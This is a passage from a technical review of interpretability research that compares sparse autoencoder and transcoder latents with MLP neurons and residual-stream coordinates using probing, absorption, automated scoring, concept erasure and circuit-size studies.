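Probes on neurons scored higher than probes on transcoder latents in all nine pairs, at every k in the table. In each pair, a probe on one neuron scored within 0.02 of a probe on four latents, and a probe on four neurons scored within 0.02 of a probe on sixteen latents. On these tasks, a probe needed roughly four times as many latents as neurons to reach the same average score.

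For each task, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported the layer with the best test score, which inflates the results for both neurons and latents. Their second set of scores for k = 1 is up to about 0.03 lower, though neurons still lead. The latents may also lack some information altogether. For example, the transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B left about 15% of the variance of the MLP's output unexplained. SAE latents might do better or worse than transcoder latents, since the two have different training objectives.

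The tasks where transcoders did better consistently involved detecting pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 common phrases such as "public health". Half of the examples contained the phrase, and the rest contained one of its words without the other. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single latent had an average AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the best single neuron. With eight units, latents and neurons performed almost equally well. This fits the earlier finding that compound words take several neurons in early layers. A large dictionary can have a separate latent for each of many common phrases, while an MLP layer has far fewer neurons available for this.

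A unit can score well on the phrase test without responding most strongly to the phrase. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single unit and found the text that activated it most strongly in a large sample of web pages. This text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. A neuron could therefore separate "public health" from "public" and "health" fairly well in the test set while responding most strongly to something else. The match rate also varied between dictionaries with similar AUROCs. For two Qwen 3 4B transcoders, the latents matched the phrase in 21.7% and 2.6% of cases.

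### Latents and dense probes

An engineer who wants a toxicity classifier may not care how many units it uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help engineers build better probes. They collected the 113 datasets that Shabalin and Piotrowski later used. The tasks include identifying front-page headlines, judging whether one statement follows from another and recognising happy tweets. They ran most of the experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

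The ordinary probes were dense, meaning they could read the whole activation vector at the last token, and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, from SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 or about a million latents. To avoid favouring either side, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated an engineer choosing a probe. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with only ordinary probes available and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

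They expected latents to be more useful under difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful units should leave less to learn from the data. They tried four such conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of examples containing the concept.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Covariate shift:** test examples that differ from the training examples, such as texts in another language, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. This covered eight datasets.

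Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Under label noise and covariate shift, validation data are a poor guide to test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but not predictably enough to help someone choose between methods.

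This is good evidence against using current SAEs to build the most accurate probe. But the dense probes could use every residual-stream coordinate, and no probe was limited to a few MLP neurons. Sixteen latents could therefore be less accurate than a dense probe and still more accurate than sixteen neurons, so the comparison is not evidence that neurons are more compact.

In secondary results, SAE probes improved as k increased, while dictionary size made relatively little difference. If larger dictionaries had put each concept into fewer latents, we might have expected them to do noticeably better at small k. The selection rule also picked some irrelevant latents. On a task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest differences in means included one for materials in scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by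 relevance and kept only the top one, the probe's AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. A larger k can therefore make a probe worse when the extra latents reflect quirks of the training set.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a new kind of SAE that outperformed the available baseline SAEs on Karvonen and colleagues' probing tasks at both layers tested, but its advantage on the 113 datasets was marginal.

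### Concepts with many parts

A defender of SAEs could reply that a low score at small k may reflect the concept more than the SAE. For example, whether a headline belongs on the front page might depend on whether its subject is an election, a war, a disaster or one of several others. Even an ideal SAE might have a separate latent for each subject and none for "front page".

Suppose there are ten such subjects, all equally common, and each has a perfect latent. A probe that reads one latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18 and its AUROC is 0.55. With five latents, the F1 rises to 0.67 and the AUROC to 0.75. The probe is perfect only when it reads all ten. Karvonen and colleagues offer some indirect support for this view, suggesting that the latents' growing lead over principal components may mean that SAEs are particularly good at capturing concepts that require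 several latents.

The reply is a reasonable defence of SAEs, since a dictionary can describe a network accurately without having one entry for each human category. But it doesn't make latents more compact. If detecting front-page headlines takes one neuron or ten latents, neurons are the more compact units for that concept.

Composite concepts also can't explain all of the poor results. Testing this requires data whose true features are known. *SAEBench* notes that board games provide such data, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses board-game models to evaluate SAEs for that reason. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead generates artificial activations from known features. Its best SAE reached a probing F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the full activations averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. Each target was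 a single feature, so an ideal SAE would have had one latent for it. The shortfall must therefore come from the SAEs or their training.

### Feature splitting

SAE training can also divide a simple concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter, then recorded the residual stream at the word's token. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the SAEs they tested performed as well as the probes.

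One reason is *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents represent a concept that one latent could have represented. In an SAE on the model's first layer, one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens beginning with a capital "L". A probe for the letter improved markedly when k rose from 1 to 2, whereas a probe for "N" hardly changed. To count splits, Chanin and colleagues treat a latent as another part of the concept if adding it to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs split letters more often.

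Splitting raises k by one for each extra part. This isn't necessarily a problem for interpretation, because the parts are easy to find and each has a clear meaning. Someone interested in capital letters might even prefer the separate parts.

### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In another of these SAEs, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most such tokens but not on "short", where a second latent, which responded to "short" and its variants, activated instead. The second latent's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that component. Setting the second latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "S" component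 from its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The penalty on activations explains why this happens. Let s be a direction of length one for "starts with S", and w a perpendicular direction of length one for the word "short". The vector for "short" is then s + w. There are two ways to rebuild it exactly:

- The SAE can use one latent for s and one for w, each with an activation of 1. The activations add up to 2.
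- It can use a single latent with direction (s + w)/√2 and an activation of √2, and leave the "S" latent off. The total is about 1.41.

The second way has a lower penalty and a lower L0, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce it, because an "S" latent that reads s − w has the value 1 on other words that start with "S" and 0 on "short".

An SAE latent can miss some instances of a general concept even without superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. Human concepts often form such hierarchies. For example, every pig is a mammal, and everything red has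 a colour.

Absorption can raise the number of latents a concept needs by much more than splitting does. Suppose the main latent covers 80% of the tokens that start with "S", and twenty other latents have absorbed the rest, each covering one word that makes up 1% of those tokens. Detecting every such token then takes 21 latents. This would be hard to see in the curve of F1 against k, because adding the second latent raises F1 only from 0.889 to 0.895. That is well below the threshold for a split, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that one latent is enough. An engineer who did the same when monitoring a model for deception could miss the cases that matter.

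Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more in wider or sparser ones. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect. Very sparse SAEs tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while denser ones had the reverse, so changing L0 mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

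Matryoshka SAEs use a different training method, which helps more. They learn nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest. This makes the small group more likely to represent general concepts completely. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly in every other design they tested.

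MLP neurons have no penalty like the one that pushes SAE latents to stay inactive. Ye and colleagues measured a benchmark absorption score, where lower is better, of 0.000 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and 0.087 for SAE latents. But the model with random weights scored 0.007, so a score near zero doesn't show that a few neurons are enough to detect a first letter.

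## Whether a unit stands for one concept

Detecting a concept may take fewer units if the units are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one concept. A unit that responds to both academic citations and Korean text cannot distinguish the two by itself, so a citation detector needs at least one more unit to rule out Korean text. If most latents are monosemantic and most neurons are not, we might expect detectors to need fewer latents than neurons.

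### Scoring a unit by describing it

Reading thousands of units by hand is slow, so researchers usually automate the work. In automated interpretability scoring, one language model describes what activates a unit, and a second uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to describe neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to latents in four steps:

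1. They ran the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and rescaled the unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the activation on every token, and asked it to explain when the unit activates.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5 and asked it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these activated the unit strongly, and five were random fragments on which its activation varied.
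4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score.

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one dictionary as examples. A latent for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The highest score, 0.57, went to a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, less strongly, to personal names and some nouns. A unit can score well without standing for one concept, because a good description may list several unrelated things.

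The method can also miss a second concept. The description comes from the strongest activations, where one concept may dominate. Random fragments are meant to correct for this, but there are only five. If a second concept accounts for a tenth of the fragments that activate a unit, there is a 59% chance that none of the five contains it. When Cunningham and colleagues scored units on random fragments only, scores fell considerably for every method, though latents still scored highest.

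A low score is also ambiguous, because the unit may respond to several things or to one thing that the language model failed to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the models of the time sometimes did poorly on patterns involving the next or previous token rather than the current one.

### The first comparisons

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units per method in each layer of Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and 512 residual-stream coordinates. Their dictionaries had 1,024 latents. They compared the latents with residual-stream coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen so that the distribution of activations along them is as far from a bell curve as possible). The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers. By the fifth layer they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last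 layer they had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that units near the output may be easier to explain by the words they make the model predict. One latent in the last layer, for example, promotes closing brackets. GPT-4 saw only the text that activated the units, so its explanations may have missed such effects. Another possibility is that SAEs work less well in later layers.

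The residual-stream coordinates scored no better than random directions, as we would expect from the rotation argument, so the main comparison shows little about MLP neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on MLP neurons. Many of the latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, and the average excludes the rest.

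In the same experiments, dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream had coordinates scored about as well as larger ones, so the latents' advantage doesn't come only from having more units. A latent specific to one concept can still cover only part of it. One latent activated almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, but separate latents covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The SAEs also left out a lot, since replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

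Bricken and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their one-layer model, because they trained the SAE on the MLP neurons themselves. One of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted the evidence. This is strong evidence about that model, but its neurons may have been unusually polysemantic, because it had only 512 MLP neurons to represent all its information about text, compared with 9,216 in each layer of Gemma-2-2B.

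Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE reconstructed the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier MLP layer, so in principle its latents could have been copies of individual neurons, making the SAE unnecessary. To check, they took a random subset of the roughly one million latents in their smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

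This rules out copies, but a neuron could still respond to a latent's concept along with others. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, and a neuron is active on all of those tokens and on ten other kinds of token that are equally common. If both are either on or off, their correlation is 0.30. The result is therefore what we would expect if the latents were separating concepts that polysemantic neurons mix together. It would also fit a latent unrelated to any neuron. When Templeton and colleagues inspected some of the best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance in meaning.

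They then examined 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They also scored 100 of each with the automated method, using Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and make the predictions. The latents scored significantly higher on average. In a third test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well each unit's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The latents again did better, this time compared with neurons from the preceding layer.

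These are MLP neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates, and the model was a commercial one, so this is better evidence than the main results on Pythia-70M. However, the SAE reconstructed only about two thirds of the variance of the activations, and the rest has no latents to score. If the rest is harder to interpret, a sample of latents makes the model seem more interpretable than it is. Sampling neurons avoids this bias because the neurons together make up the full activations.

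Templeton and colleagues also show that it can take a lot of work to establish what a single latent stands for. One latent activated on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python code. It activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it did not represent typing errors in general. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

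### Separating labelled concepts

Units can also be examined using labelled texts instead of descriptions. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how differently a unit behaves on each label. They call the model's own units neurons, but these are residual-stream coordinates, taken after the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The five datasets label words by part of speech (POS) or by the type of name they belong to (NER), news stories by topic (AG News), short texts by emotion, and encyclopedia entries by category (DBpedia).

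For each concept in a dataset, they first selected the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of all the selected units appeared on every concept's list. For the four parts of speech, this share was about 38% for coordinates, 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000. Some of this difference may come from the outlier coordinates that many models have in the residual stream, since a coordinate that is very large on every input will appear on every list.

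A unit on several lists may still behave differently for each concept, so they also developed a score based on the whole distribution of its activations. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activation on inputs with concept i, for k concepts, and let M be the average of these k distributions. The unit's separability is

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference in the numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If all k concepts are equally common, it is the number of bits that the unit's activation reveals about which concept is present. The most it can reveal is log₂ k, so D runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. A layer's score is the average over its units.

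| Units | L0 | POS | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| Gemma SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
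| DeepSeek coordinates | – | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek SAE | – | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Latents scored higher than coordinates on every dataset in both models. Their advantage was large even though the activations came from the final layer, where latents in Pythia-70M had almost no advantage on automated scores. Among SAEs of the same size, the sparser one always scored higher.

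A unit can have a perfect separability score without being monosemantic. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on science. It responds to all four topics but scores 1, because the topic can always be identified from its activation. A unit whose activation is 1 on sport and 0 on everything else is more monosemantic, but it provides only 0.81 of a possible 2 bits of information about the topic, so the formula gives it 0.64. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this low score with a special rule that assigns 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept.

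The special rule, which gives a score of 1 to any unit that activates on only one concept, helps latents much more than coordinates. A coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so it nearly always has activations from every concept. A rare latent that activated by chance on just one sports story would automatically score 1. Sparser SAEs are likely to have more latents like this, so some of their advantage may come from the rule. It would be useful to recompute the scores without rare latents.

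The pattern was also less uniform in an earlier version of the paper (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), which included two datasets of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, IMDB and SST-2. On SST-2, coordinates scored 0.183, the SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.386, and the one with 65,000 scored 0.219. The larger SAE, which was also sparser, therefore lost most of the smaller one's advantage over the coordinates. Making the SAEs sparser also sometimes lowered the score, which fell by 18% on SST-2 when L0 went from 116 to 55. The published version replaced both film-review datasets with the two that label words, so its uniform pattern partly reflects the choice of datasets.

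### Erasing a concept

If a unit's activations on sport overlap little with its activations on other topics, it should be possible to suppress sport without affecting the rest. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this by editing activations just before the model chose a label. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation x came from the target concept i:

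π(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + … + fₖ(x))

APP then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x). For example, if the target concept is sport and an activation of 3 is three times as likely on sport as on each of the other three topics, π is 3/6, so APP halves the activation. APP doesn't change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average for the target concept, because the estimates are unreliable there.

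A successful erasure lowers the model's accuracy at recognising the target concept but not the other concepts. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the target concept and on the other concepts, in percentage points, for APP on Gemma-2-2B. The latents come from the SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93.

| Dataset | Coordinates: target | Coordinates: others | Latents: target | Latents: others |
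|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| AG News | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| DBpedia | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| NER | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

On four of the five datasets, APP removed much more of the target concept through latents than through coordinates, and still did little damage to the other concepts. On the fifth, parts of speech, using latents lowered accuracy on the other concepts by 27.8 points. Fereidouni and colleagues mainly report the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the drop on the others, and by that measure latents also do better on parts of speech (30.2 against 22.4 for coordinates). But an engineer who wanted to leave the other concepts alone would probably prefer coordinates for parts of speech.

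The coordinates' small effects aren't due only to a gentle method. Range masking, another method, suppresses a relevant unit whenever its activation falls in the range typical of the concept. On DBpedia, applying it to coordinates lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on the target concept, but also by 18.9 points on the others. No method tried on coordinates removed nearly as much as APP did through latents with so little damage to the other concepts.

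The latents' advantage over coordinates depended on suppressing units partially rather than setting them to zero. Across four SAEs, five datasets and two measures of selectivity, APP worked better on latents in 38 of 40 comparisons. AURA, an existing method that reduces each unit by a fixed fraction according to how well it detects the concept, worked better on latents in all 40. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better on latents in only 19. On parts of speech, zeroing the relevant latents lowered accuracy equally on the target and on the other concepts, so it wasn't selective. Zeroing should have been selective if each concept had its own latents, so this result suggests that many of the latents with high activations on one concept also carry information about the others.

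In the DeepSeek model, APP was again more selective on latents for four of the five datasets by accuracy, but it raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 when it edited coordinates. On Gemma, the increase was below 0.9 for both kinds of unit. An edit can therefore be selective among a handful of labels and still considerably damage a model's general ability to predict text.

Across both models, layers with higher separability scores allowed more selective erasure, with a correlation of 0.77 for the partial methods. But SAE latents score higher than coordinates on both measures, so much of this correlation could come from the difference between the two types of unit.

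APP shows that latents mix these concepts less than residual-stream coordinates do, but it doesn't show how MLP neurons would compare. None of this is direct evidence about compactness, because APP doesn't measure how many units a concept needs. In the residual stream it edits every coordinate, and among latents it edits every one that activates on at least a tenth of the target concept's examples.

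### Units in image models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* proposes scoring a unit by how similar the images that activate it are, which requires no descriptions or labels. A separate image model, DINOv2, measures the similarity of each pair of images. The unit's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its score is the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs rather than the total weight, but that could not produce the reported scores for sparse units.) A unit that activates only on koalas scores high, while one that activates on both telephones and rulers scores lower.

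The study applied this to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The original units were again residual-stream coordinates, or the outputs of CLIP's final projection. The table gives results for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the projection outputs, with about 20 active latents per image.

| Units | Best unit's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same number of units | 0.82 | 0.16 |
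| SAE, 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| SAE, 16 times as many | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 |

An SAE with no more units than the layer it reconstructs had much higher scores, and about 90% of its latents scored higher than the original units. As in Pythia-70M, a larger dictionary isn't necessary for cleaner units. Sparsity seems to matter more. Raising the limit from one latent per image to 50 lowered the average score from 0.37 to 0.07, but increased the variance explained by the reconstruction from 31% to 75%.

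The gap between latents and original units is less informative than it looks. The original units all score 0.0135, give or take 0.0002, and we would expect more variation if they responded to different things. The likely reason is the rescaling. An original unit takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, a typical image has a weight near the middle of the range rather than near zero. Nearly every pair of images then counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. Such a unit would therefore score low even if its strongest activations were all on koalas. A latent is zero on most images, so only the images that activate it affect its score.

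People tended to agree with the score. They saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, and judged the higher-scoring unit more focused in 79% of cases. Agreement was only slightly above chance when the two scores were close, and over 90% when the scores were furthest apart. But because people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, their answers don't show whether a dense unit deserves a low score for its weaker activations.

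### More readable neurons

An automated score depends on the description as well as the unit, so a better description can raise a neuron's score without any change in the neuron. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a language model to describe neurons and kept the best of several candidate descriptions for each one. They described every MLP neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reported that the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Neurons may therefore have scored poorly in earlier comparisons partly because of their descriptions.

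Better descriptions make neurons more useful for understanding what a unit does, but they don't make the neurons monosemantic. For example, "citations, HTTP requests and Korean text" could be an excellent description of a neuron, but an engineer who lowered that neuron's activation to suppress citations would also disturb how the model handles HTTP requests and Korean text.

Whether a neuron seems to stand for one concept also depends on whether researchers count it as one unit or two. In many recent models, an MLP neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and the two signs may mean different things. A neuron that is strongly positive on legal text and strongly negative on recipes looks polysemantic if one description has to cover both. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by treating the two signs as separate units, which requires no training or extra compute.

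Neurons have generally done better in more recent comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are nearly as interpretable as latents, and Arora and colleagues find that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as those of latents. These results are consistent with the finding that a random latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is easier to describe than a random neuron, but they suggest that the difference is smaller, or matters less, than the first comparisons implied.

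### Random units and chosen units

The useful number is the share of concepts that have a good unit, which a random sample of units does not measure. Someone who wants to monitor toxicity, for example, will search for the best unit, so the average quality of the others hardly matters to them. Suppose that 5% of a layer's neurons and 60% of an SAE's latents are monosemantic. Random samples of equal size would then contain about twelve times as many monosemantic latents as monosemantic neurons. But if one of those neurons responds to Python code, someone looking for Python code loses nothing by using neurons, while someone looking for the phrase "living room" needs the SAE if a latent stands for it and no neuron does.

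Comparing best units instead of averages can reverse a ranking. In the table for CLIP, the SAE with 64 times as many units has the highest best score but the lowest average of the four SAEs, so someone who reads latents at random would do better with a smaller dictionary. The highest-scoring latent may also be of little use, because a latent that activates on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

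Probing with one unit is closer to what a user would do, and its results are less favourable to latents. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, the best single MLP neuron did better on average than the best transcoder latent. But their test of common phrases showed that a neuron chosen this way may respond most strongly to something other than the phrase it was chosen to detect. If that other thing is more common in the user's data than in the test data, the neuron will raise false alarms that did not appear in the test.

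Searching for the best unit, unlike sampling units at random, risks picking one that matches the labels by luck, and the risk grows with the number of units. Suppose a user has 16 labelled texts and every unit is on or off at random, with equal probability. Each unit then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching all 16 labels. A dictionary of 65,536 latents would contain one perfect match on average, while a layer of 9,216 neurons would contain 0.14. Real units don't turn on at random, but a user with few labels still has more reason to doubt a perfect match from a latent than from a neuron, and either is worth checking on new texts.

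Random samples are more relevant to someone who has no particular concept in mind. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour might run a model on some prompts and read whichever units are most active. They can't choose the best unit for a concept they haven't thought of, so they depend on typical units being readable. Even so, the sample should come from the units that are active on the auditor's prompts. Templeton and colleagues gave every latent the same chance of selection, so a latent that activates once in a million tokens, which the auditor might never see, counted as much as one that activates on every page.

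## How many units account for a model's behaviour

A unit can detect a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. If latents capture concepts more compactly than neurons, circuits made of latents should be smaller.

Most comparisons use subject-verb agreement. A language model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and a lower one after "The secretary near the cars". Researchers can generate many such pairs from a template and use a single number to measure how strongly the model favours one verb form over the other.

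### Finding and scoring a circuit

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and record every unit's activation.
2. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference for the correct verb. This estimate is the unit's *attribution*.
3. Average the attributions over the pairs, and keep the k units with the largest.
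4. On new sentences, set every other unit to its average activation and measure the preference again.
5. Repeat for other values of k.

The averages in step 4 come from both singular and plural subjects, so a unit held at its average carries no information about the current subject.

Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

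faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the intact model − m with no units)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the intact model − m with no units)

"No units" means that every unit takes its average value. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with no units. If m is 4 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4. If m is 2 with everything except the circuit, completeness is 1/4. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the units outside it should contribute nothing. Evaluating a circuit requires both scores, because a faithful circuit may still have a duplicate elsewhere in the model.

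These counts include a unit once for each token position where it appears in the circuit, so a circuit of 200 neurons may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

The exact method for step 2 is to give one unit the activation it has in the other sentence, run the rest of the model again and see how m changes. This would be very slow for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Using gradients is much faster. The gradient measures how fast m changes as a unit's activation changes, and multiplying it by the difference between the unit's two activations estimates the full effect. The estimate is poor when this rate varies between the two activations. *Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between them.

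### Under 100 latents or 1,500 coordinates

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, provided the best-known evidence that latents give smaller circuits. They studied four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, from simple sentences ("The parents are") to sentences with a clause between subject and verb ("The athlete that the managers like does"). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of coordinates in the vector it was trained on. They chose units using integrated gradients with ten points.

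Fewer than 100 SAE units accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But Marks and colleagues call any coordinate a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. Their neurons were coordinates of the same three kinds of vector that the SAEs decomposed, so the comparison did not include MLP neurons.

The SAEs left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. Marks and colleagues treated this reconstruction error as an extra unit at each place and position, and these units could join the circuit like any latent. Counting each error as one unit makes the latent circuits look smaller than they are, because each error is a vector of 512 numbers. They acknowledge that error units can't be fairly compared to neurons, and they also scored the circuits without them. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did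 limited damage, but removing those of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any number of latents could reach.

The completeness results are less open to this objection. Setting a few latents to their averages eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb, even with all the error units left in place, while doing the same with coordinates took hundreds of them. Latents therefore seem to concentrate the information about agreement much more than these coordinates do.

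Marks and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable the units were. The crowdworkers rated latents significantly more interpretable than neurons, and latents from the circuits more interpretable than random latents. The "neurons" here are again coordinates rather than MLP neurons.

Even a small latent circuit can be hard to read in full. Marks and colleagues labelled by hand an 86-unit circuit for subject-verb agreement across a clause. Some latents detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a phrase or clause modifying the subject, and others promoted the matching verb form. This account of how the model does the task is clear and plausible, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour, because the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

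### Using MLP neurons instead

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four kinds of sentence and adding MLP neurons. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose units and 40 other pairs to score the circuits. Their SAEs had eight times as many latents as coordinates, and the circuits could again include error units. They tested each type of unit separately. When they traced MLP neurons, for example, the attention heads ran as usual, so the resulting circuit describes only what the MLP blocks contribute.

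With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. The model, sentences and attribution method were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of unit.

A neuron affects the MLP's output by adding a multiple of one down-projection column, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. If a single neuron supplied all the information about number, and its effect were spread equally across the output coordinates, keeping that neuron would preserve the whole effect. Keeping 100 output coordinates instead would preserve about 2.4% of it, and preserving half would take 2,048 coordinates.

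The attributions fit this explanation. MLP neurons had a wider spread of attributions than MLP-output coordinates, with more extreme values, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total. The most important neurons were distributed fairly evenly through the model's layers, whereas the most important MLP-output coordinates were mostly in the last two. Arora and colleagues suggest the underlying reason is that MLP neurons form a privileged basis.

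Changing the unit removed most of the latents' advantage, but with integrated gradients the neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits.

### Choosing the neurons better

To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), an attribution method that Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed at about the same time (*RelP*, 2025). RelP multiplies a difference in activation by a modified gradient, computed as if the model's nonlinear steps were linear.

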